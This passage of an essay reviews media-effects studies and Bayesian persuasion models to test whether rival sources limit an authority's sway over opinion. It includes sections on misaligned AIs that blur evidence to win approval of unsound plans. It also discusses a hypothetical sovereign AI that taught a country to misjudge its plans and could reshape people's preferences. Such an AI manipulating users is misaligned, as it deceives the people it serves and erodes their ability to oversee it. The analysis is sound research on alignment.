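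A weak reply could even backfire. Some people who read a strong argument for the plan and a weak one against it ended up favouring the plan more than if they had read only the strong argument, perhaps because they decided that the opponents had nothing better to offer. The prince might therefore benefit from letting his least convincing critic speak on the radio. This supports Madison's point that rivals need comparable strength.

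A "strong" argument in these experiments is a persuasive one, and it can be false. Competition brought people back to roughly what they would have thought without either argument, whether or not those views were sensible. In the January country, the AI's teaching had raised approval of unsound plans from 30 per cent to 96. A rival who exactly cancelled that teaching would bring approval back to 30 per cent and make the vote informative again. But this works only if people still have views of their own to go back to. Chong and Druckman's participants had grown up among competing parties, churches and newspapers. Two opposed messages might do much less for people who had learned all their values from one authority.

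Such experiments can also miss influence that has already happened, because participants may have heard the arguments before they arrive. They can overstate influence on opinions that change easily and soon change back.

### Who speaks last

Real debates take months, and the two sides rarely speak at the same moment. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages on issues such as the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Messages that arrived together cancelled out, as before. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave much more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed from it and to discount what came later.

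Timing can therefore matter as much as the quality of the argument. Suppose any message moves opinion by 10 points and loses half of its effect each week. If the prince's critic spoke three weeks ago and the prince speaks today, the critic's effect has shrunk to 1.25 points and the prince leads by 8.75, although their arguments were equally good. A prince with a daily broadcast will usually have spoken last. With careful listeners the advantage lies in speaking first, which a prince can easily do if he runs the schools.

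*Counterframing Effects* (Chong and Druckman, 2013) found that the effect of a late reply depended heavily on how firmly people held the opinion the first message had given them. Weak opinions were easy to reverse after a delay, but people with strong opinions resisted, and repeating the reply to them could be counterproductive. So a newspaper that exposes a lie about the dam ten years after everyone learned it at school may convince mainly the people who never cared much about the dam.

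Real campaigns also do not always have two evenly matched sides. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied ballot measures on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, which raised much the same question as the urban growth experiment. No government in these states silenced either side, but Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias point out that voters sometimes hear mainly one side, and that framing can still shift opinion in a contested campaign if one side has more money and better organisation.

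### A television channel in Russia

In Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, the government backed a new party, Unity. The main state-controlled channels supported Unity and attacked its chief rival, Fatherland–All Russia. NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Access depended largely on where transmitters happened to stand, which let *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compare otherwise similar areas with and without NTV.

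Where people could receive NTV, the government party's share of the vote was 8.9 percentage points lower and the main opposition parties' combined share was 6.3 points higher. Turnout was 3.8 points lower, so some of the effect may have come from people staying at home. People who already disliked the government may have chosen to watch NTV, so Enikolopov and colleagues also used a survey that had asked people a month before the election how they meant to vote. Among people with the same intentions, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition.

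An effect of 8.9 points is very large, since field studies of campaigns often find almost none. Unity won about 23 per cent of the national vote. If the effect was the same everywhere, the party would have won about 30 per cent without NTV. Russia's parties were new and few voters were attached to them, which probably made opinion unusually easy to move.

The study can't show that NTV's viewers were better informed. NTV's coverage favoured the political friends of its owner, Gusinsky. The channel had been just as independent during the 1996 presidential election, but it supported Boris Yeltsin because its managers feared a communist victory. Voters that year heard much the same thing from all of the several national channels. NTV's separate ownership made little difference to what viewers heard until Gusinsky disagreed with the government.

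NTV did not stop the government for long, either. Vladimir Putin, whom Unity supported, won the presidency in March 2000 with about 53 per cent of the vote while NTV was still broadcasting critical reports. A year later the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel, and many of its journalists left.

Prewar Germany is a rare case in which control of radio changed hands while the transmitters stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse reception. From the late 1920s, the republic's government used radio for political news favourable to itself, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the broadcasts. By the election that March, radio was instead winning votes for the Nazis. The Nazis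 were also arresting opponents and closing newspapers in those weeks, but they did so in places with poor reception too, so repression alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

German radio was not a rival to the government in either period. The government controlled radio, so its opponents could lose access overnight, and they did before the last election they could contest.

### What Montesinos paid

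Taking over a station attracts attention, so a government that wants to look democratic may prefer to bribe the owner. Vladimiro Montesinos, secret-police chief to Peru's president Alberto Fujimori (1990–2000), bribed judges, politicians and the media on Fujimori's behalf. Montesinos kept receipts and filmed many of the meetings, partly so that nobody could betray him without being ruined too. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out which check on the government cost him the most to remove.

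Montesinos paid most of the politicians between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and most senior judges $5,000 to $10,000. He paid the owner of Channel 4, which had the largest audience, $1.5 million a month. A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician. McMillan and Zoido estimate that he spent less than $300,000 a month on a majority in Congress, perhaps $250,000 on judges, and more than $3 million on television.

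Montesinos's payments bought him a good deal of control. Channel 2 signed a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired and barred any mention of a candidate without his written approval. One tabloid had set prices of $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full-page article. Montesinos told associates that he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

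McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on the government. Montesinos behaved as if he thought so, since he spent a lot of his own time on it as well as the state's money. But the size of a bribe also depends on what the seller can earn elsewhere, and a station owner has a large business to lose. It depends on the number of possible sellers too. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so if one member asked too much he could approach another. A station he left alone could broadcast whatever the others suppressed, so each owner was in a strong position to bargain. The prices may reflect how hard it was to silence *all* of television more than how much any one channel influenced voters.

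Montesinos left one station alone, the cable channel Channel N. Its monthly fee was more than most Peruvians could afford, and it had only tens of thousands of viewers. Channel N and a few independent newspapers operated throughout the 2000 campaign, but Fujimori still won a third term in an election widely regarded as rigged.

In September 2000, opposition politicians obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. They played it at a press conference, and Channel N broadcast it. Other channels then showed it too, including ones that had taken Montesinos's money. Once the tape was public, their silence would have done little to protect him and would have lost them their viewers' trust. Within days Fujimori announced new elections in which he wouldn't stand. He later fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

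A very small rival can therefore matter a great deal if it releases something larger outlets can't ignore. But Channel N had been broadcasting for over a year without such an effect. It needed the tape, which existed only because Montesinos had made it. Peruvians also needed little persuading to disapprove of a man handing over a pile of cash. They might have found a misleading account of the dam much harder to judge, even if Channel N had shown them all the accounts.

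### Free access in Beijing

Peruvians could hardly avoid the tape by the end of the week, but people can usually ignore a rival source if they want to, as Chen and Yang (2019) found in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They gave university students in Beijing free software for getting around China's internet censorship and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students offered the software never used it, and those who did spent hardly any time on blocked foreign news sites.

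Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for a few months, for instance by offering small prizes for quiz questions that they could answer by reading the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped, and some later paid for the software themselves. The encouraged students knew more about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less, and were more pessimistic about the economy. Students who had access but no encouragement showed no comparable change.

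This comes close to Zaller's test for elite domination, which asks whether people would keep their opinions if they knew more. Many of these students changed theirs, suggesting that some of their earlier trust depended on what they hadn't read. They also kept reading foreign news once they had tried it, which suggests that they had been avoiding it because they underestimated it. The *New York Times* has its own slant, so the change in their opinions doesn't measure how wrong the old ones were. The participants were also students at elite universities answering a survey, so the experiment doesn't show what most Chinese people would do with the same software.

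The students told their roommates only a little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang used a simple model to estimate what would happen if many more people had access. They concluded that censorship might survive, because few people would look for sensitive news and those who found it would tell too few others.

China's government has sometimes created demand for foreign news by accident. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, it blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that many users noticed the censorship because it took away something they used every day, and they got software to evade the block and keep sharing photographs. The same software gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and blocked news sites, where some began to read about politics.

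The AI in the January country hasn't blocked anything, so nobody there would have that experience. People have no habit to defend and no particular reason to look for other sources. A small independent newspaper could publish freely there for years and have as little effect as the unused software in Beijing.

Demand for alternative news sources can also be low in countries without censorship. Americans who watch Fox News, a conservative channel, are free to switch to its competitor CNN. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week in September 2020. Compared with similar viewers who weren't paid to switch, they learned more about topics Fox had covered little, such as how other countries were handling the pandemic, and moderated some of their views. They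 were also less likely to think that Fox would report it if President Trump did something bad. When the payments ended, most of them went back to Fox and the effects largely faded. Unlike the students in Beijing, they didn't develop a lasting interest in the alternative, perhaps because they already knew about CNN and had decided against it.

### West German television

In all these cases, the authority tended to lose support when people paid attention to the rival source. In East Germany, West German television may instead have increased support for the regime. Its signal didn't reach the area around Dresden, which lay too low and too far from the transmitters and which other East Germans called the valley of the clueless. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared young people there with young people elsewhere in East Germany, using surveys that a state research institute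 had carried out in 1988 and 1989 and kept secret.

East Germans who could watch Western television were *more* satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government than those who could not. Kern and Hainmueller think this is because they watched it mainly for entertainment. West German channels had better films and shows, and watching them made life under a dull and intrusive government easier to bear. People in the Dresden area, who could not receive these channels, also applied to leave the country at a higher rate, which is harder to dismiss than a survey answer.

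The finding depends on the assumption that, apart from television reception, Dresden didn't differ from other districts in any way that affected political attitudes, but its history and economy might well have made a difference. People may also have been cautious with a state institute, even in an anonymous survey, though this could explain the result only if their caution varied with television reception. Still, the study weakens the suggestion that seeing the West on television taught East Germans to reject their government.

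*Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kern, 2011) found no evidence that the 1989 protests spread faster or further where people could watch Western television.

*Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) studied the same months and found a different kind of effect. In 1989 East German television said little that was true about the thousands of people leaving through Hungary, while Western channels showed them leaving. The study combined East Germans' weekly ratings of their state television with daily records of what the Western news had reported. Viewers who could see that state television contradicted the Western reports rated it lower. The two results are compatible. People may have watched Western television for films for years, but that summer it covered something they badly wanted to know about and their own government was plainly misreporting. It is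 also a smaller step to disapprove of the evening news than to disapprove of the government.

### A channel that divided its audience

A more recent field experiment in Russia studied an independent online television channel and found results less encouraging for the opposition than those for NTV. The channel seems to have polarised people instead of turning them all against the government, and its effect depended on their social media use. John Stuart Mill observed in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that an opinion rooted in feeling can become more stable when the weight of argument is against it.

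In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) found a similar pattern with Russian state television in Ukraine. Pro-Russian parties did better in the 2014 elections where Ukrainians could receive the broadcasts. The broadcasts had the largest effect on people who already leaned towards Russia and were somewhat counterproductive among those who leaned strongly towards the West.

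The difference from 1999 may partly reflect how people came across the channels. Many Russians had NTV on for its films and saw the news because it came next, whereas an online channel mostly reaches people who look for it. Russians also had much firmer opinions about Putin by then than they had held in 1999 about a party founded three months before the vote. If this explains the difference, a rival source is most effective while people are still making up their minds, and would be less effective if introduced after an authority had been teaching everybody for a generation.

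Polarisation can still limit an authority's influence, since manufacturing consent is hard when 40 per cent of the country firmly distrusts it. But an authority that needs only 51 per cent support can tolerate that distrust, and may even benefit if hostile coverage makes its supporters more loyal.

### With fewer rivals and with none

The main argument's third premise is that only rivals keep an authority's influence on opinion within bounds. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a rival can substantially reduce this influence if it disagrees with the authority, has arguments of similar strength, and reaches people who pay attention. A rival source has little effect just by existing, as the unused software in Beijing shows. The strength of the arguments mattered in the framing experiments, but these lasted weeks at most and the researchers supplied the audience.

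East Germany is evidence that rival channels are not the only limit on what a government can get people to believe. People around Dresden had no Western television and heard the state's broadcasts every day, yet they were if anything less satisfied with the government than other East Germans. Shortages and the police may have limited the broadcasts' influence, though people there also had churches and relatives in the West, which were rival sources of a sort.

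None of these studies observed a public with no rival sources. Even the Russians who couldn't receive NTV had newspapers and neighbours, and Beijing students had parents who remembered the 1980s. The studies compare places that had one source more or less, so extrapolating from them to a public with none would be risky. The last rival source might matter much more than the others, as Channel N did once Montesinos was paying the rest of Peruvian television.

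The studies also mostly miss any deterrent effect of a free press. If a government drops a bad plan because it expects reporters to find out, no votes change. Comparing vote shares would then understate how much the press restrained the government, especially where governments feared the press most.

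## Formal models of one persuader against several

A mathematical model can compare a public that has rival sources of opinion with one that has none, which a field study can't do. Economists usually start from Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how one party can influence another's decision just by choosing what evidence the other will see. "Bayesian" means that the listener revises her beliefs by the laws of probability, so the persuader can't systematically mislead her.

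### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a courtroom example. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she dislikes both kinds of error equally. A prosecutor wants to convict everyone. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but not which ones. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

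If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 times. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30 people and is always right. The prosecutor's best choice is a deliberately imprecise test that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. A defendant with a "guilty" result then has exactly a one-half chance of being guilty, so convicting is as good as acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 people, though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

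The judge is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, or 70 of the 100 defendants. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, so the investigation has helped only the prosecutor.

Still, the prosecutor can't get every defendant convicted. If a share *p* of defendants is guilty, and *p* is below one half, he can get at most a share 2*p* convicted, because the judge will convict a group only if at least half of it is guilty. The judge limits him even though he has no rival, because she has her own aim and can reason about how he chose the evidence. The main argument's third premise is therefore false in this model, since something other than a rival limits the persuader. But this protects the judge poorly, because she is no better informed for her purposes than if she had never met him.

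### A defence advocate and a second prosecutor

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence advocate who always wants an acquittal. Either side can run any investigation at no cost, and each can add to what the judge learns but can't take away what the other has shown her.

Suppose the prosecutor uses his blurred test, so that the judge is about to convict a group of 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The advocate's best reply is to prove that one of the 60 is guilty. That leaves 29 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and the judge acquits them all. Now the prosecutor gains by proving that one person is innocent, which leaves 29 of each, and the judge convicts them all. The advocate then exposes another guilty person, and the two continue until the judge knows who is guilty and who is innocent.

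In the model both sides choose at the same time, but the reasoning is the same. As long as the judge is unsure about a defendant, the side that is about to lose would do better by revealing more, so only full disclosure is stable. The judge convicts 30 people and is right every time, although neither lawyer cares about the truth and the advocate would have told her nothing without an opponent.

If the newcomer is a second prosecutor, the outcome may not improve. Both prosecutors can order the same blurred test. Neither can make the judge less informed than the other has made her, and neither wants to make her more informed. She therefore still convicts 60 people and is still right 70 times. Full disclosure is also stable, because if one prosecutor reveals everything, the other can't hide anything. Gentzkow and Kamenica call predictions of this kind "seemingly unappealing", since both prosecutors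 prefer the blurred test and would presumably settle on it.

Real rivals usually agree about some things and disagree about others. In another version of the trial, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge must decide only whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. The lawyers still want opposite verdicts, but both also want to keep terrorist groups from learning about the CIA's methods. If they put weight *c* on secrecy, with *c* between 4 and 25, the judge's final belief that the confession was legal can settle anywhere except strictly between ½ − 1/√*c* and ½ + 1/√*c*. If *c* is 16, she may end up only 75 per cent sure either way, and be wrong in a quarter of cases. If the lawyers had colluded, they would have told her nothing, and she would have been wrong in 30 per cent of cases. Rivalry helps her very little here because the rivals both want secrecy, much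 as Ingham feared about parties that agree on a policy.

### How far the courtroom generalises

The advocate can respond so effectively because he can investigate anything the prosecutor can. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that without some such condition on what each side can reveal, the effect of competition on disclosure is "ambiguous in general". Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied directly opposed persuaders who run independent experiments, and showed that most such conflicts still end in full disclosure. But their exact condition for full disclosure can't hold when there are more possible states of the world than choices open to the listener. A yes-or-no vote on the prince's dam would fail it, because there are far more than two possible sets of facts about a dam. This may matter less than it seems, since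 voters don't need every fact to choose correctly between two options.

Competition can also make the listener worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two senders with identical interests who both want to answer an important question for the listener and leave a trivial one open. A single sender with those interests would answer the important question. But if each of the two expects the other to answer the trivial question, neither can keep it open, and neither then has any reason to answer the important one.

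*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals that compete to be chosen, each disclosing only the quality of its own proposal. It shows that each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but that disclosure becomes full only in the limit of infinitely many, so two rivals may leave much undisclosed.

In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had people play a game with one sender and a game with two competing senders who spoke in turn. Two senders together revealed more than one, and the listener earned more, but she did not get the full information that the theory had predicted. This is roughly what one would expect from people who understand their interests but make mistakes.

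### A single misaligned AI

Computer scientists have begun to use these models for AI. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked how much a person can learn from one AI whose aims differ from the person's own. In their model, the world consists of *n* facts, each either 0 or 1. The person wants to guess as many correctly as possible. The AI sees them all and wants the person to guess 1 as often as possible. For example, the facts could represent *n* plans that an AI has proposed, with a 1 for each sound plan. The person wants to approve only the sound ones, and the AI wants approval for all of them.

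Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the number of correct guesses the person could expect without the AI's help, and *R*<sub>max</sub> the most they could expect when the AI informs them in the way that suits it best. Yachbes and Tardos proved that

*R*<sub>max</sub> ≤ (*n* + *R*<sub>0</sub>) / 2.

The AI can therefore raise the person's score at most halfway from what it would have been without the AI to a perfect score. The person's own score can't be worse than coin-flipping, so *R*<sub>0</sub> is at least *n*/2 and the ratio *R*<sub>max</sub>/*R*<sub>0</sub> is at most 3/2.

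The proof relies on a strategy that is always available to the AI. The AI invents a second description of the world, drawn at random with the same odds as the real one, and shows the person both without saying which is real. Wherever either description has a 1, the person can reasonably guess 1. The AI's best strategy must do at least as well for the AI as this one. Because the AI gains whenever the person wrongly guesses 1, its success limits how well the person can do.

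The ratio of 3/2 is a ceiling, and the person may gain nothing. If the facts are independent, *R*<sub>max</sub> equals *R*<sub>0</sub>, because the AI can treat each fact as the prosecutor treats each defendant. With ten independent plans, each with a 30 per cent chance of being sound, on average the AI would win approval for six and people would judge seven correctly, the same number as if they had rejected all ten. When the facts are related, the AI may be unable to blur each one by exactly the amount it would like, and the person can then gain something. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six related facts in which the expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26.

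### Several AIs with different faults

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful result about several misaligned AIs. In its model, a user, Alice, can consult *k* AIs before she acts. Each AI company first commits to how its AI will converse, much as it would fix a model's weights before release. Alice knows how each AI behaves, talks to them and chooses an action *a*, whose value to her depends on the state of the world *y*. Her utility, *u<sub>A</sub>*(*a*, *y*), measures how good the outcome is by her own standards, and AI number *i* has utility *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*).

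None of the AIs has to share her aims. Instead, some weighted average of *their* aims must come close to hers. There must be weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

−ε ≤ *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *w<sub>k</sub>U<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u<sub>A</sub>*(*a*, *y*) ≤ ε.

The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the AIs' utilities, so the condition requires Alice's utility to lie within ε of that hull, up to a constant.

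The main example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every AI prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs and two AIs, and each AI adds 0.2 to the value of prescribing its own sponsor's drug. On average, both drugs gain 0.1, so their ranking doesn't change, and adding a constant of −0.1 cancels the bias and makes ε zero. The biases no longer fully cancel if one option has no sponsor. If there is also a cheap generic that none of the sponsors sells, the average favours both branded drugs over it by 0.1, and the best available constant leaves an ε of 0.05.

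Collina and colleagues prove three main results, each of which holds in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no company would gain if it alone changed its AI. The simplest assumes that a perfectly aligned AI could tell Alice exactly which action is best for her. Alice then does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned AIs than she would with the aligned one. In the example with the generic, the doctor loses at most 0.1.

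Suppose ε is zero and Alice is doing worse than she would with an aligned AI. Any company could switch to behaving like an aligned AI, and Alice would then act the same way whichever company had switched. Since no company wants to switch, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the outcome after a switch. Averaging the companies' preferences with the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* gives Alice's preferences, so she must also like the present outcome at least as much, which contradicts the assumption.

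The second result allows Alice to be less than perfectly rational. She reports her estimates honestly and tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. The result holds if her knowledge and the AIs' knowledge overlap so that learning one makes the other less valuable. In the third result, Alice tests all the AIs and then uses only the best. She again comes within 2ε of what an aligned AI would give her, without any assumption about what she or the AIs know.

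Collina and colleagues also tested whether the hull condition is realistic. On 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, a language model with one set of instructions stood in for Alice, and the same model with 100 rewordings of those instructions stood in for the AIs. The best weighted combination of the AIs had about half the squared error of the best single AI. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by real people, the error fell by over 70 per cent. The pattern was similar but weaker on OpinionQA, which compares nine language models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys.

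These tests measure average error, but the theorems require a bound that holds for every action and state. The AIs in the tests also didn't compete with each other. A hundred rewordings of one prompt are a poor substitute for rivals, because copies of one AI may share whatever fault matters most. Collina and colleagues simulated competition separately, in small artificial games with up to six AIs. Alice never did worse than the theory predicted, and adding a second AI usually helped her a good deal.

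The courtroom with a defence advocate fails the hull condition badly. The lawyers care only about the verdict, so any average of their utilities depends only on the verdict, while the judge cares whether the verdict is correct. The smallest possible ε is ½, so the judge is guaranteed only "the best outcome less 1", which rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge still gets full disclosure. Opposed interests and cancelling biases are therefore separate ways for a listener to become well informed, and a society that lacked one might still have the other.

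Under either route, the rivals have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues describe a different trial that satisfies the hull condition exactly, but in which each lawyer behaves as if the judge heard nobody else. Of every 90 defendants, 60 are guilty. The judge would convict everyone by default, so the prosecutor says nothing. The advocate runs a test that cannot distinguish 30 of the guilty defendants from the 30 innocent ones, and the judge acquits all 60. The judge gets a third of the cases wrong despite having two sources with opposite biases. An opposition newspaper that takes no account of the government's claims may be of similarly little use.

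### One message for everyone, or one for each

Alice stands for a single user, or for many who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), by most of the same researchers, extends the model to users who want different things. If each company can give each user a differently behaved AI, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with an aligned AI, under a version of the hull condition. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, there can be equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful.

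Suppose two newspapers both know how a new water tax will work. The first wants farmers to understand the tax, but cares twice as much about keeping townspeople uninformed. The second wants townspeople to understand it, but cares twice as much about keeping farmers uninformed. Both groups will read whatever either paper prints. Each paper would therefore gain 1 and lose 2 by publishing the story, so both stay silent. If they could print separate editions for farmers and townspeople, the first would inform the farmers and the second would inform the townspeople.

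Personalisation helps in the model because several companies compete over each user. Everyone in the January country already has a personal adviser, but that alone does not bring the same benefit. The same paper cites earlier work showing that a single sender can use private messages to exploit each listener individually.

The guarantee has another limit that bears on the main argument's fourth premise. Its benchmark is an aligned AI that knows only what all the competing AIs know. If one AI understands a thousand relevant facts and its rivals understand only ten of them, the theorem guarantees users the benefit of only those ten. Much weaker rivals therefore don't force the strongest AI to share what only it knows.

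### What the models hold fixed

All of these results assume that the listener knows how each persuader chooses what to reveal and draws the right conclusions from it, or nearly so. Few people know how their adviser decides which worry to raise first. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption by letting a leader sometimes replace an official report with a message of the leader's choice, without the listener being able to tell. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the judge can also absorb any amount of evidence without effort, so nobody can hide the advocate's evidence among irrelevant documents.

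The persuaders in these models don't make deals, either. In equilibrium, each does what is best for itself given what the others do, whereas Montesinos paid Peruvian television owners to keep quiet. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria can be very hard to compute. They also acknowledge that the assumption that persuaders commit to a fixed way of conversing fits today's AI models better than ones that keep changing as they go, as a sovereign AI presumably would.

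In the models, evidence can't make a listener worse at judging, because she could always ignore it. The prosecutor, for example, can't make the judge less accurate. For this reason alone, the models don't cover the January country, where people became worse at judging the AI's plans after years of teaching. If half of the plans are sound, the share they judged correctly fell from 80 per cent to 51 per cent.

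The prosecutor also can't change what the judge wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) take "preferences and initial beliefs as given" in the working-paper version of their article. Initial beliefs are the less serious problem. If the prosecutor had taught at the judge's law school and convinced her that half of all defendants were guilty, she would convict everybody without evidence. An advocate who revealed everything would correct that, unless the school had left her completely certain.

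Changing what she wants is different. Suppose the school had taught her that convicting an innocent person is only a quarter as bad as freeing a guilty one. She would then convict anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of guilt, which includes every defendant before any evidence is heard. Full disclosure would still save the innocent, since she would still rather acquit them. But if she had come to value convictions for their own sake, she would convict innocent defendants even after the advocate proved their innocence. Another teacher might have talked her out of it, and the framing experiments suggest that opposed appeals to people's values can offset each other, but these models don't represent that kind of contest.

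An authority that could change what people want could satisfy the hull condition without any rivals. If a single AI changed Alice's preferences to match its own objective exactly, *u<sub>A</sub>* would equal *U*<sub>1</sub>, the weight on that AI would be 1, and ε would be zero. The theorem would then guarantee her an outcome as good as any aligned AI could provide, measured by her altered preferences.

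## Other limits on what rulers can make people believe

In the courtroom model, the judge limited the prosecutor even when the prosecutor had no opponent. Real rulers may face similar limits. If so, the main argument's third premise, that *only* rival powers limit an authority's influence on opinion, is false. Political scientists and philosophers have suggested several other limits. Most are real, but some work only if somebody besides the ruler can reach the public.

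### Opinions that leaders can't easily move

Zaller's 1992 book explained how people pick up opinions from politicians and other elites. He later decided the book had neglected opinions that elites can't easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He gave up his parable of honest specialists partly because the history of abortion in American politics looked nothing like it. Feminists and religious conservatives, not scientific experts, fought their way into the two parties and made them take opposite sides on abortion.

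Many voters then adopted their party's position on abortion, but some who cared about the issue changed parties instead. They could do so only because there was another party to join. In a one-party state, such voters could keep their opinion, but the party would lose nothing by ignoring it.

Zaller also gave more weight to what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, the opinion people will hold later, often at the next election, once a policy has had its effects and the opposition has attacked it. In 1963 President Kennedy privately thought the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but he told a journalist that he couldn't "give up a piece of territory like that to the Communists" and still win re-election. Polls at the time showed no deep public commitment to Vietnam. Neither Kennedy nor his successor, Lyndon Johnson, tried to persuade the public to accept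 a defeat, and Zaller infers that they expected to fail. He thinks studies of persuasion probably exaggerate leaders' power, since leaders mostly argue for things they think people will accept.

So public opinion did restrain two presidents. But Kennedy feared what voters would think after the Republicans attacked him, and the Republicans had been campaigning against communism since the late 1940s. With no opposition, he might have been able to present withdrawal as common sense.

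Leaders can also move opinions that look firm. In 1971 President Nixon announced wage and price controls, which contradicted his party's principles. Support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37 per cent before his speech to 82 per cent after it.

### Americans and the Iraq war

In Zaller's model, people need cues from party leaders before they can evaluate a persuasive message. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus (2012), in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, argue that many Americans judged the case for the Iraq war without such cues. Their book *Going to War in Iraq* relies mainly on surveys taken after the attacks of September 2001, after Congress authorised the war in October 2002, and after the invasion. They found that President Bush's campaign for the war didn't raise support among Republicans, who already favoured it, and that Democrats and independents turned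 against the war even though few Democratic senators were criticising it at the time. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review*, the book contrasts an uncritical national press with regional newspapers, and 60 per cent of Americans then read a daily paper.

Zaller replied that voters did have cues from Democratic leaders. In the House, 61 per cent of Democrats voted against authorising the war, and Al Gore, the party's presidential candidate in 2000, had opposed it in a widely reported speech. *Influence from Abroad* (Hayes and Guardino, 2013) attributes much of voters' opposition to the war to foreign critics, such as French and United Nations officials, whom American media often quoted. The political scientist Adam Berinsky thought Democrats simply turned against whatever Bush supported, according to The Monkey Cage, a politics blog.

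Only Berinsky's explanation works without a critic speaking out, and it relies on party loyalties formed over decades of competition. Feldman and colleagues may well be right that people can resist a president without an opposition party to lead them. But their findings hardly count against the view that people need rival sources of opinion, because a regional newspaper and a French diplomat are also rival sources that the president can't silence.

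### How hard people are to persuade

Rulers might not need rivals to restrain them if persuasion rarely worked. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own, in which canvassers talked to voters at their doors. Their best estimate from the earlier experiments was that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election changed the vote of about one person in 800, an effect they treat as zero.

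Campaigns did better in a few situations. Contact months before an election often had an effect, but it faded before people voted. Contact also worked in primaries and ballot-measure elections, where it moved votes by about three percentage points on average. In one state, the group behind the nine experiments used early trials to find persuadable voters and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners.

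Kalla and Broockman explain this pattern largely by competition. By the last weeks of a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have heard both sides' arguments, so one more visit adds very little. In a referendum, voters have no party label to go by. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that a ruler without rivals would persuade nobody, because they measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. A ruler who runs the schools and the news controls most of what people have heard. Broockman and Kalla later ran experiments with 291 messages, reported in *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, and found that voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. A ruler would presumably persuade people most easily on subjects where they had no other information.

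Mercier (2017) argues more generally in *How Gullible Are We?* that people are not gullible, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe, trust a source according to its competence and goodwill, and examine its arguments. He reviews research on propaganda, advertising, religious conversion and rumours, and concludes that all of them change far fewer minds than we tend to assume. People especially resist beliefs that would leave them worse off if they acted on them. When they do accept a falsehood, it is usually because it fits what they already thought.

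Research on prewar German radio supports him on this last point. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one.

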